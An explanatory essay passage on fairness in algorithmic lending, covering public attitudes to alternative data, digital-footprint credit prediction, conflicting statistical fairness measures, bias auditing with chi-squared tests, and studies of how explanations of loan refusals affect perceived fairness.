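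For comparison, the team asked spectators to imagine that Bank B avoided British tax by registering in the Cayman Islands. Those in the neutral group said they would move 155p, which was 127p more than before. The warnings added 35p to 45p, roughly a third as much. But the tax question was hypothetical, and people may be harsher when nobody loses money.

Spectators may have objected to the unequal result more than to the data. Bank A also used salary, which the warning about sex listed as one of Bank B's proxies. The warning added that men and women might get different amounts of credit. Spectators were not told which sex would get less, or whether the difference would reflect real differences in repayment. They might have been much less hostile to a bank that described the same data without mentioning the consequences.

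The Behavioural Insights Team's data hardly support its suggestion that the people most at risk of discrimination feel most strongly about it. Women took somewhat more than men after the warning about sex, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 13% of the spectators belonged to an ethnic minority, and the team could not have reliably detected a difference of less than £1 between ethnic groups.

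Spectators also took less from Bank B when they expected the computing techniques to be more accurate, by about 13p for each step on an eleven-point scale. This figure may be unreliable, because the report gives two versions of the question and one of them swaps the banks' labels. If spectators saw that version, some may have answered the wrong way round.

The team then asked spectators whether they would change their transfer if Bank B really were more accurate. Transfers fell in all four groups (last column of the table), but they fell most under the neutral description, so the extra penalty for a warning did not shrink. For the warning about sex, it rose from 34p to 48p. People who had not previously expected Bank B to be more accurate barely changed their transfers if they had read a warning about sex or ethnicity. Greater accuracy seems to reassure people who think computers are unreliable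 much more than it reassures people who mind that a bank treats groups differently.

### Unfair but allowed

People can also consider an algorithm unfair without finding a bank's use of it more objectionable. *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* (Utz, 2024) reports two online experiments with 594 and 399 participants, who imagined applying for a large loan and saw how often the bank's algorithm had mistakenly approved people who could not repay. In one version, the error rates were almost the same for men (8.3%) and women (8.4%). In another, they were 10.8% for men and 6.2% for women, so the errors favored men. A third version had the same gap between married and single people.

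Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far the algorithm disadvantaged certain groups. The even-handed version scored 4.74, the one that favoured men 5.13 and the one that favoured married people 5.18. But participants gave all three versions similar ratings for whether it was appropriate for the algorithm to make such decisions. The second experiment dropped the version about marriage and widened the gap between men and women to 12.8% against 4.2%. The discrimination rating rose from 4.42 to 5.26, while the permissibility rating fell from 3.59 to 3.37, a change that was not statistically significant.

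Misunderstanding explains part of this. In the first experiment, only 47% of those who saw the algorithm that favoured men could say afterwards whom it favoured, compared with 77% in the second. Among people in the second experiment who understood the figures, permissibility ratings did fall significantly, from 3.62 to 3.18, though Utz had not planned this analysis. The measure is also odd, because some participants may have thought that giving people loans they can't repay doesn't favour them.

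Many participants also had doubts about automated lending whether or not it was biased. The even-handed algorithm, too, scored below 4, the middle of the permissibility scale. Ratings of fairness and permissibility correlated at about 0.4, so fairness matters, but people evidently consider other things too.

Women did not object more than men to the algorithm that favoured men, although Utz had expected them to do so out of self-interest. In the first experiment, women rated the even-handed algorithm as more discriminatory than men did (5.00 compared with 4.49). They may have expected a bank's algorithm to be biased against women.

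Women in the first experiment rated the algorithm that favoured married people as the most discriminatory. Yet among women who understood the figures, those who saw this algorithm gave it a higher average rating for permissibility (4.00) than other women gave the one that favoured men (3.37). The first average comes from just 26 women, so the difference is only suggestive. They may have thought that a couple with two incomes can repay more easily, which would make marriage at least relevant to a loan. Utz treats marital status as an unprotected trait, although American credit law protects it.

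### Phones, email addresses and night-time shopping

Most people can see why a lender would ask about salary, but the relevance of much alternative data is less obvious. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes "mainstream" alternative data, such as utility and phone bills, from "fringe" data, such as shopping habits, social-media profiles and location.

Some of the fringe data predict default surprisingly well. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that delivered first and gave customers 14 days to pay. The purchases were in effect small, short loans, averaging €318 for customers with a credit score. They counted a customer as in default if the shop sent the debt to a collection agency after three reminders.

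The study used ten pieces of information that any website can collect from its visitors, together called a digital footprint. These were the type of device, its operating system, the email provider, how the customer reached the site, the time of day, whether the customer blocked tracking, whether the email address contained the customer's name, whether it contained a number, whether the customer mistyped it, and whether the customer wrote only in lower case.

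| | Lower-risk customers | Default rate | Higher-risk customers | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop computer | 0.74% | Mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Operating system | Apple's iOS | 1.07% | Android | 1.79% |
| Email provider | T-Online | 0.51% | Yahoo | 1.96% |

Customers with a credit score defaulted 0.94% of the time on average. Clues predicted default better in combination. Customers with an Apple computer and a T-Online address defaulted 0.36% of the time, compared with 4.30% for those with an Android device and a Yahoo address. Some of these clues are probably proxies for income, since T-Online sells its email service with fairly expensive internet packages and iPhone owners tend to be richer.

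Lenders often measure a model's accuracy by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen customer who paid a better score than a randomly chosen customer who defaulted, so 50% is no better than a coin toss and 100% is perfect. The credit bureau's score had an AUC of 68.3%, and the ten footprint items had an AUC of 69.6%. Together they reached 73.6%, because the footprint largely captured things that the bureau's score did not. In the version published two years later, Berg and colleagues (2020) say more cautiously that the footprint matches the bureau's score.

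The footprint worked about as well for customers whose credit history was too short for the bureau to score. On purchases that Berg and colleagues had not used to build the model, its AUC was 68.8% for these customers and 68.3% for the rest. This is the main argument for alternative data, since it could help a lender find reliable borrowers among people with little credit history. About 3 billion people lack an adequate credit history, according to *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026) by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that works with private business.

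But the customers of a German furniture shop are very different from most of those people. Those without a score had a confirmed identity, a delivery address and internet access, and the shop had already turned away anyone whose predicted default rate exceeded 10%. A prediction can also count against an applicant with little credit history. The shop's customers without a score defaulted 2.5% of the time, and a lender that knows which of them use an old Yahoo address may lend to fewer of them.

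### Relevance, privacy and control

Customers who ordered between midnight and six in the morning defaulted at a rate of 1.97%, about twice the average, but 98 out of 100 still paid. A nurse who shops after a late shift could reasonably say that the hour has nothing to do with whether she will pay, even though it improves the shop's predictions overall. Customers who mistyped their email address could say the same about their typing errors, since 95% of them paid.

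Judging applicants by their friends is even harder to defend, because applicants can't control their friends' payments the way they can control their own. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* quotes a criticism of the company Lenddo for refusing applicants who were Facebook friends with someone who had repaid a Lenddo loan late.

Applicants can change some other parts of their footprint more easily than others. Anyone can start using capital letters, though if enough people do, capitals will no longer predict anything. Buying an iPhone would be harder for someone who needs a loan. Berg and colleagues worry that people may become afraid to express their personality online once they know lenders are watching. They also expect regulators to check whether footprints are proxies for traits the law bars from credit scoring.

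Loan apps raise more serious privacy problems. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), based on fieldwork in Kenya, describes start-ups that collected the text messages on borrowers' phones, a practice called "SMS scraping". People in the industry repeatedly told the researchers that more alternative data would extend credit to excluded groups and raise lenders' profits.

*The Cost of Convenience* (2026) examined 434 Android loan apps from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. Among apps that the authorities had approved, 141 broke national rules and 147 broke Google's. Several sent contacts, text messages or location from the phone before the user had registered. Many apps use such data to harass and shame borrowers who fall behind on payments, along with their friends and relatives. After the researchers reported their findings, Google removed 93 apps with more than 300 million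 installations in total.

Recent research covers the data that apps collect better than it covers borrowers' opinions of that collection. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) reports interviews with people with limited literacy, many of whom used Pakistani mobile wallets. Thirty said that no app or device had ever told them how it protected their data, and three said that one had. These answers concern apps in general, but people can hardly have accepted a use of their data that nobody explained to them. When the idea was explained to Americans in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, cited by the Behavioural Insights Team, 68% considered it unacceptable to calculate a personal finance score from many types of consumer data.

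### What small-business owners say a score misses

Applicants sometimes want a lender to consider more information, but only of certain kinds. Abbas (2025), in *Lending by Algorithm*, interviewed twelve owners and financial managers of small and medium-sized businesses in the United States and Britain. They thought a lender should look more closely at how reliably a business pays and how well it copes with setbacks. A bakery that kept paying its suppliers after losing its biggest customer has shown reliability and resilience that its latest income figure may not reflect.

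Abbas contrasts these views with a random forest that relied mainly on income and digital banking activity, and concludes that algorithms and borrowers give weight to different things. The model's AUC was 0.998, which is suspiciously high next to the 0.736 that Berg and colleagues achieved by combining a credit score with a digital footprint. Abbas, too, advises caution, because the data are limited and don't include sex or race.

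A more basic problem is that the model predicted whether a customer had accepted the bank's offer of a personal loan, not whether the bank had approved an application or whether anyone had repaid. The paper describes the data as 5,000 anonymised loan applications, but Abbas describes them on the dataset's own page, *anonymized loan applications USA_ETL* (2025), as records of bank customers from a marketing campaign.

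The data are probably not real either. The columns match those of a well-known teaching dataset about a fictional "Universal Bank", which *Data dictionary UniversalBank* describes as synthetic. Another copy, Gok's *Personal-Loan-Modeling* (2022), names the bank "Thera Bank" and also has 5,000 customers, of whom 480 accepted the offer. *Exploratory Data Analysis*, a student-style exercise with the Universal Bank data, reached an AUC of 0.976 with ordinary logistic regression, so a very high AUC on these data is unremarkable.

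This undermines the paper's comparison, because the model could not give weight to payment reliability when its data contained no payment records. Real credit scores rely heavily on payment records, so they already include part of what the owners asked for. Abbas also reports that the model approved people with little education a third as often as those with advanced degrees. But the lowest level of education in the teaching data is an undergraduate degree, and "approval" means that the customer accepted an offer.

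The interviews don't depend on the model, and their main point is plausible, though twelve people are too few to represent small businesses in general. A lender could use a firm's bank transactions to learn about some of what the interviewees mentioned, such as how the firm got through a bad year, but the owner would have to let the lender see every payment in and out of the account.

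## Which pattern of approvals counts as fair?

People who agree about what information a lender may use can still disagree about whether the resulting approvals are fair. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants from one ethnic group and 40% from another. Some people would call this discrimination, while others would first ask how many people in each group repay their loans, or how many reliable applicants the lender turned away. Researchers have developed a statistical measure of fairness based on each of these reactions, and a lender can do well on one and badly on another.

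### The measures

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, count more than twenty definitions of fairness in machine-learning research, but most arguments about lending involve only a few.

Approval-rate parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. With P for probability and a vertical bar for "among", this means

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

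The approval ratio shows how far a lender is from parity:

approval ratio = lower approval rate ÷ higher approval rate

A common rule of thumb is that the ratio should be at least four-fifths, or 0.8. The rule comes from hiring guidelines adopted in 1978 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the American regulator for discrimination at work. Under those guidelines, a lower ratio generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule has less authority in lending. According to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022), comparing the approval rates of two groups of borrowers is usually not enough, because the higher American courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants. The rule's future in hiring is also uncertain. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the regulator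 was close to dropping its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, presumably the ones that contain the rule.

The ratio can also make a large difference look small. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.82, but the second group's refusal rate is ten times as high.

Equal opportunity compares only people who would repay a loan, and requires that they have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) and used loans to explain it.

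P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

Calibration concerns the score instead of the decision. It requires that people with the same score have the same chance of repaying in every group:

P(repays | score s, group A) = P(repays | score s, group B), for every score s

These measures can disagree. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants from each group, each with a high or low score. In both groups, 90% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers would repay. The lender approves all the high scorers and nobody else.

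| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, approved | 700 | 400 |
| High scorers who would repay | 630 | 360 |
| Low scorers, refused | 300 | 600 |
| Low scorers who would repay | 150 | 300 |
| Everyone who would repay | 780 | 660 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 40% |
| Share of repayers approved | 80.8% | 54.5% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, and the lender applies the same cut-off to everyone. But the approval ratio is 0.57, well below four-fifths. The lender also fails equal opportunity, because it turns away 300 of the 660 reliable applicants in group B but only 150 of the 780 in group A.

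### What it would take to close the gap

In the opening section's example, a lender earned $800 on a repaid loan and lost $6,000 on a default. With those figures, the average loan to a high scorer earns

0.9 × 800 − 0.1 × 6,000 = $120

and the average loan to a low scorer earns

0.5 × 800 − 0.5 × 6,000 = −$2,600

The lender therefore makes $132,000 on its 1,100 loans and would lose an average of $2,600 on each low scorer it added. It can close the gap by approving some of group B's low scorers or by refusing some of group A's high scorers.

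| Target | Approve low scorers from group B | Refuse high scorers from group A |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio of 0.8 | 160 people, costing $416,000 | 200 people, costing $24,000 |
| Equal approval rates | 300 people, costing $780,000 | 300 people, costing $36,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 346 people, costing about $900,000 | 227 people, costing about $27,000 |

Refusing more people in group A is far cheaper, but it helps nobody in group B. An auditor who checks only whether the two figures match would still accept it. Approving more people in group B helps the reliable ones, but half of the new borrowers would default. Approving enough low scorers to reach equal opportunity would also raise group B's approval rate to about 75%, higher than group A's, so equal opportunity is a different target from equal approval rates.

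Both methods require the lender to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. In the United States this could count as disparate treatment, which Kumar and colleagues describe as explicitly treating individuals differently on a prohibited basis.

The example exaggerates the cost because it has no applicants between a 50% and a 90% chance of repaying, and real lenders do. With the same profit figures, a loan to someone with an 87% chance of repaying loses only $84 on average, so a lender with many applicants just below the cut-off could narrow a gap much more cheaply.

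### Why the measures conflict

The conflict does not depend on the numbers in the example. In any group,

share of repayers approved = approval rate × repayment rate of approved loans ÷ repayment rate of the whole group

The share of repayers approved is 0.70 × 0.90 ÷ 0.78, or 80.8%, for group A and 0.40 × 0.90 ÷ 0.66, or 54.5%, for group B. Suppose the lender instead approves equal shares of both groups and the approved loans are equally safe. If the groups' overall repayment rates differ, the share of repayers approved must differ too, and the lender fails on equal opportunity.

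Calibration alone is slightly less restrictive. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a score can be calibrated even if people above the cut-off repay more often in one group than in the other, because their scores may be distributed differently above it. A calibrated score could therefore, in theory, give both groups equal approval rates and equal opportunity. This would take an unlikely coincidence, and approved borrowers from the group that repays less would necessarily default more often.

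Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about scores. They asked for calibration and two further conditions: people who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would default. In lending terms, let r be a group's repayment rate, y the average score of its repayers and x the average score of its defaulters, with scores expressed as chances of repaying. If the score is calibrated, the average score of the whole group equals r, so

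r = r × y + (1 − r) × x

which rearranges to

r ÷ (1 − r) = x ÷ (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so r must be too. The exception is perfect prediction, where every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0, so the right-hand side becomes 0 ÷ 0. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the groups repay equally often or the lender can predict perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a lender can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of these special cases. Their result applies equally to a loan officer who estimates each applicant's chance of repaying.

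Even perfect prediction would not equalize approval rates. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve 78% of group A and 66% of group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule.

This work grew out of an argument about criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that passed Northpointe's test was bound to have unequal error rates.

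### What each side replies

The best argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everybody. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if high scorers in group B repaid less often than high scorers in group A, the lender would have a reason to look at an applicant's group as well as the score. Defenders of calibration can also cite Hurlin and colleagues, who warn that equal approval rates could lead to more defaults in the group they are supposed to help, and that a default is likely to harm a person much more than a refusal. The South African experiment described earlier found that riskier loans did borrowers more good than harm on average, but about 70% of those borrowers repaid in full, so the finding may not hold for loans on which half the borrowers default.

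Critics reply that calibration is too easy to achieve. Suppose the lender ignores the credit files of all 1,000 people in group B and gives each of them the same score, a 66% chance of repaying. The score is calibrated because 660 of them would repay. But it is below break-even, so the lender refuses everyone in the group, including those 660. Checking for equal opportunity would reveal the problem, because none of group B's repayers would get a loan.

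Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a reason to collect better data on groups they can't assess well. Normally, when a lender can't tell reliable applicants from unreliable ones in some group, the reliable ones suffer by being refused. Under equal opportunity, the lender loses money instead. This is a good argument if better data exist and the lender can get them without the intrusions described in the previous section. It is weaker if the lender responds by refusing more people in group A.

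Equal opportunity is also hard to measure in practice, because it depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid, and lenders have repayment records only for people they approved. In the example, a lender that had always refused low scorers would have to estimate their repayment rate from other borrowers or approve a few low scorers as an experiment.

Approval-rate parity needs no repayment records, so an outsider can check it with only the decisions and the applicants' groups. It also avoids relying on past repayment, which may reflect how lenders treated each group. If lenders used to charge group B higher interest, the higher instalments may have caused some of its defaults, and a calibrated score would build those defaults into its predictions. But parity doesn't restrict which applicants the lender approves within each group. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could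 choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy parity. They also think it perverse that parity can forbid a lender from approving exactly the applicants who would repay.

A compromise is to compare approval rates only among similar applicants, which is close to what American courts expect. In the two-group example, the lender passes this test because it approves every high scorer and refuses every low scorer. The result depends on which applicants count as similar. In the postcode example from the previous section, comparing applicants with the same final score would show no difference between the ethnic groups, but comparing them by their scores before the lender added the postcode would show the whole gap.

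Treating people with similar records the same can even hurt the group it is meant to protect. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of car insurance, where women have fewer serious accidents than men with the same driving record. Charging both the same price therefore overcharges women for their risk.

Mathematics can't settle which of these considerations matters most, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation.

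### How people divide the money

Researchers can ask people to judge outcomes, even though few have an opinion about calibration. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked American participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk about a loan officer with only $50,000 to lend and two people who had each applied for a $50,000 business loan. Participants rated the fairness of three options from 1 to 9: giving all the money to the applicant with the better repayment rate, splitting it equally, or dividing it in proportion to the two rates.

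In the first experiment, 200 people each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates, ranging from 55% and 50% to 100% and 20%. They rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for all four pairs. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but not when the rates were further apart.

The second experiment had 1,800 participants and added the applicants' race. One applicant was a white man and the other a black man, and the better rate was randomly assigned to one of them. Participants again preferred the proportional split, although they did not clearly prefer it to the equal split when the rates were 55% and 50%. Race affected how participants compared the other two options.

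| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Rated fairer if the white man repaid more | Rated fairer if the black man repaid more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,200 and $23,800 | Equal split | Equal split |
| 70% and 40% | $31,800 and $18,200 | Equal split | No clear difference |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | No clear difference | All to the better applicant |
| 100% and 20% | $41,700 and $8,300 | No clear difference | All to the better applicant |

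Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action, because participants were more willing to reward the better applicant when he belonged to a historically disadvantaged group. The pattern's consistency across the table makes it more convincing, but it comes from separate tests of the two versions, so it is only suggestive.

People may prefer a proportional split partly because they like compromise, and it always lies between the other two options. It is also a strange way to lend, because a lender with the profit figures used above needs a repayment rate of at least 88% to break even and would refuse both applicants, whose rates are 70% and 40%. Someone who needs $50,000 to open a shop may also have little use for $18,200.

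Saxena and colleagues call the proportional split "calibrated fairness", but the term is unrelated to calibration as defined above. Their participants compared two individuals, not the approval rates of two groups, so the experiments can't show whether people would choose approval-rate parity or equal opportunity. The experiments do show that most people think repayment should matter and that many don't want the better applicant to get all the money.

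### When the groups differ

A more recent study, *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), asked about groups, though in medicine. It described a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Participants learned how accurate a model trained on each race alone would be, and how much training data the hospital had for each race. They then rated three versions of a joint model on a seven-point scale. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B. The joint model could be 88% accurate for both, 83% for both, or 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

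When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a joint model that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint model that kept the difference. They rated it significantly above the one that gave both races the average accuracy, but its lead over the one that raised both races to the higher figure was less certain.

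The amount of data also mattered. When Race A had both better accuracy and more data, the three versions got similar ratings. When Race A had more data but worse accuracy, participants clearly favoured keeping the difference in most comparisons. Tong and colleagues infer that people accept a gap if they think the task is harder for one group, but are less willing to if it could come from a lack of data. Borrowers might likewise be less willing to accept a lender's model that works badly for recent immigrants because its training data included so few of them.

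It is still odd that people preferred 88% and 78% to 88% for everyone, which would help Race B and harm nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the separate models' figures. Participants may also have doubted that a joint model could reach 88% for both races.

The participants were not typical of the public. Tong and colleagues recruited them between November 2023 and January 2024 through a university's computer-science mailing lists, student dormitories and LinkedIn groups on data science. Of the 380 who began, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded another 109 for reasons such as inconsistent answers or rushing. The remaining 85 had an average age of 30, and most rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale.

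Tong and colleagues say one could replace cancer with creditworthiness without changing the setting, but an applicant who would default may still want the loan, whereas every patient benefits from an accurate diagnosis. The groups in the study also differed in how accurately a model worked, not in how many people had cancer. The study therefore offers only indirect evidence about the two-group example, in which the score is equally reliable for both groups and one group repays less often.

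### Is the gap bigger than chance?

An auditor needs to know whether a gap in approvals could be due to chance before arguing about what it means. If a lender approves seven of ten applicants from group A and four of ten from group B, the approval ratio is 0.57, the same as in the larger example. But with so few applicants, the gap could easily be due to chance.

Hurlin and colleagues use a chi-squared test, a standard way to compare the counts in a table with those one would expect if group made no difference. For approval-rate parity, the table has four cells: approved and refused applicants in each group. The test adds up

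(observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

for all four. In the two-group example, the lender approves 1,100 of 2,000 applicants, so one would expect 550 approvals and 450 refusals in each group. Group A has 150 more approvals than expected and group B has 150 fewer. The total is

2 × 150²/550 + 2 × 150²/450 ≈ 182

By chance alone, the total would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 182 is very strong evidence of a real difference. With ten applicants in each group, the same percentages give a total of 1.8, which is too low to be strong evidence of a difference.

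The auditor can use the same test for the other measures. To check equal opportunity, the auditor runs it only on people who repaid. To check calibration, the auditor sorts borrowers into classes by score, compares the two groups' repayment within each class and adds up the results.

Hurlin and colleagues tried this on 1,000 old German consumer loans, 690 to men and 310 to women. The default rate was 35% for women and 28% for men. The researchers built six kinds of model to predict repayment and checked which borrowers each would have approved. When the models could use gender, all six failed approval-rate parity. Without gender, five of the six passed every test. The sixth, a neural network, failed approval-rate parity but passed equal opportunity and calibration.

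The five models that passed the test do not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility proof, because passing means only that the auditor found no clear evidence of a difference. With 690 men and 310 women, the test would not detect a gap between approval rates of 80% and 75%. Very large samples create the opposite problem. If a lender had half a million applicants of each sex, a gap between 80% and 79.8% would be statistically significant, though few people would care about it. An auditor therefore has to look at the size of the gap as well as the test result.

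The results also depended on technical choices that most borrowers would never hear about. Hurlin and colleagues built a second decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, from the same data. They changed only the range of settings the software could try, such as the maximum number of questions in a row. The first tree had passed every test, but the second failed on both approval-rate parity and equal opportunity. The second tree's accuracy was only slightly lower, at 79% instead of 81.5%, and a lender following normal practice could have used either one.

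To find out which information was behind the gap, the researchers took the second tree and gave every applicant the same value for one item, such as the same savings. Without changing the model, they recalculated its decisions and repeated the test. If the gap was no longer significant, they flagged the item. They tried this with every value of each item and plotted the results.

The method flagged six items: the length of the loan, its purpose, the applicant's credit history, savings, current account and whether the applicant had a telephone. Lenders ordinarily ask about most of these. The telephone is more surprising because it was only weakly related to gender or default. When the researchers treated everybody as having no telephone, the gap was no longer significant and the model predicted almost as well as before. The telephone may have worked as a proxy for gender when combined with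 other items.

Deleting an item and rebuilding the model was less reliable. The gap in approval rates remained significant after the researchers removed credit history, purpose or savings, probably because the new model used substitutes in the remaining data.

Changing any one of six items was enough to pass the test, so the plots don't identify a single cause. For some values the gap only just stopped being significant, so a real difference may well have remained. The researchers also tested the German models on the same loans they had used to build them, which can make a model look better than it is. They avoided this with a larger set of Taiwanese credit-card customers, setting aside 8,575 of them for testing. Most models passed there too, but two failed approval-rate parity, and one of those also failed equal opportunity. Both datasets cover people who already had credit, so neither can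 show how the models would have treated applicants the original lenders turned away.

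## Does explaining a refusal make it fairer?

An applicant who is refused credit without reasons can't tell whether the lender made a mistake, or what to do before applying again. Many countries require lenders to give some reasons. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (2025) reports evidence that the British public wants a right to an explanation after an unsuccessful application.

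An explanation doesn't change the decision, but it can make the process fairer if it helps the applicant notice an error or work out what to change. It may only make her feel informed, which is much easier to achieve. In experiments, people who get more detail are usually more satisfied with the explanation. But some details make people worse at noticing a wrong decision, and people often misread explanations when they look for advice in them.

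### Four ways to explain one refusal

The applicant with 530 points has one late payment, uses 60% of her card limits and recently applied for credit once. Her lender, which approves only applicants who score above 560, could explain the refusal in at least four ways.

| Form of explanation | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| Factors used | We looked at late payments, use of card limits, the age of your oldest account and recent credit applications. |
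| Importance | Your late payment counted most against you, followed by your use of card limits. |
| Counterfactual | We would have approved your application if you had made no late payments in the past two years. We would also have approved it if you had used less than 30% of your card limits and made no credit applications in the past six months. |
| Exact decision rule | Your score was 440 + 35 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 530 (full points table enclosed). We approve scores above 560. |

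The ranking by importance wouldn't help her much. She can't undo the late payment, and reducing her card use to below 30% would bring her only to 555 points. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the lender to approve the application. Hers would combine the lower card use with six months without credit applications, which would add the missing 10 points. With the exact rule, she could find every such combination herself and see that the lender never considers why somebody paid late.

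SHAP, a common way to measure importance in a machine-learning model, takes the gap between the applicant's predicted score and the average prediction and divides it among the items in the application. Software finds a counterfactual by searching for a similar application on the other side of the cut-off. The exact rule may be impossible to put in a letter, since a random forest can contain hundreds of decision trees.

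Language models can turn the results into ordinary prose. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a letter about an application in an old set of German loan data. The applicant's estimated risk was 70%, above the 25% limit, mainly because the requested loan ran for 48 months, while loans for approved applicants averaged around 18. The letter also mentioned that the applicant's credit history had helped.

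### Feeling informed

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, tested how much people's opinions improve as a lender explains more. They analysed answers from 397 people on Prolific. Their average age was 26, and nearly half were students. As in the researchers' comparison of human and automated refusals, each participant read about two refused home-loan applicants. One group learned only that the lender had refused the loan and notified the applicant promptly. The other three groups also read that an automated system had made the decision, and each group got more information about it than the last.

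| Information provided | Informational fairness (1–5) | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Eleven factors, with the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| The same, plus the factors' order of importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| The same, plus three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

Ratings of informational fairness were nearly one standard deviation higher in the last group than in the first, and ratings of trustworthiness were about half a standard deviation higher. The list of factors alone had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on both ratings. The last column probably understates dissatisfaction, because the researchers counted participants who left the question blank as satisfied.

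Participants who received more information unsurprisingly gave higher ratings for informational fairness, because the questions covered, for example, whether the system explained its procedures thoroughly and whether participants had received enough information to judge those procedures. The trustworthiness ratings are more revealing, because a lender can disclose a great deal and still be unreliable.

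To find out why trustworthiness rose, Schoeffer and colleagues used a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once. Each additional level of information raised informational fairness by about 0.37, and each point of informational fairness went with 0.78 more trustworthiness. But the information also had a small direct effect on trustworthiness of −0.09. The total effect of each level was therefore

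0.37 × 0.78 − 0.09 ≈ 0.20

Among people who felt equally well informed, those who had seen more details trusted the system slightly less, probably because they found something in the details to object to. Some participants assumed that a lender that considers gender must intend to discriminate, though many were reassured when they saw gender at the bottom of the ranking. The −0.09 is less certain than the overall rise because the researchers randomised the information people received, but not how well informed they felt.

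People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly also gave higher ratings for informational fairness and trustworthiness. Each extra point of AI literacy was associated with an informational fairness rating 0.59 points higher, and these higher fairness ratings accounted for nearly all of the link between AI literacy and trustworthiness. These people may have understood the explanations better, or they may just like AI.

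Participants' comments show what each explanation left out. When participants got no explanation, 37% of their responses included a question about why the lender had refused the loan. Among people who saw the list of factors, 23% wanted to know why the lender considered these factors and not others, such as existing loans. Some who also saw the ranking asked what thresholds an applicant had to meet. Nobody who read the counterfactuals asked why the loan was refused, but 11% still wanted to know more about the criteria.

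The counterfactuals also raised new questions. One applicant, an unmarried man with a good credit history and an income of $3,069 a month, wanted to borrow $71,000 over 480 months. He would have got the loan with a co-applicant earning at least $800 a month, a term of 408 months or less, or a property in a rural area. One participant asked why a rural property should make approval easier. Another thought a longer term would make more sense than a shorter one, which is understandable, since the shorter term raises the monthly repayment from $148 to $174 before interest.

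The length of the loan came near the bottom of the ranking, even though changing it would have secured approval for this applicant. The two results are consistent because the ranking showed how much each factor mattered to the model's predictions across all applicants, while the counterfactuals concerned only him. Credit history came first in the ranking, but his was good, so it is unlikely to be the reason he was refused. A refused applicant who took the ranking as a list of reasons for the decision would draw the wrong conclusion.

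The 58-person pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern a year earlier. Ratings of procedural fairness rose as well, from 3.28 with only the factors to 3.91 with everything, but the evidence for this rise weakened when the researchers accounted for participants' gender.

Neither study compared a good model with a bad one. The researchers acknowledge that explanations would be a serious problem if they raised trust in both. They would want explanations of an untrustworthy system to make people feel better informed and trust it less.

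### Noticing a wrong decision

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note published by Britain's FCA, reports a much larger experiment on whether people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Each of the 8,860 British adults who took part accepted or challenged five decisions on credit-card applications as if the applications were their own. Two of the decisions were correct and three were mistaken refusals. Participants knew that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for correct answers.

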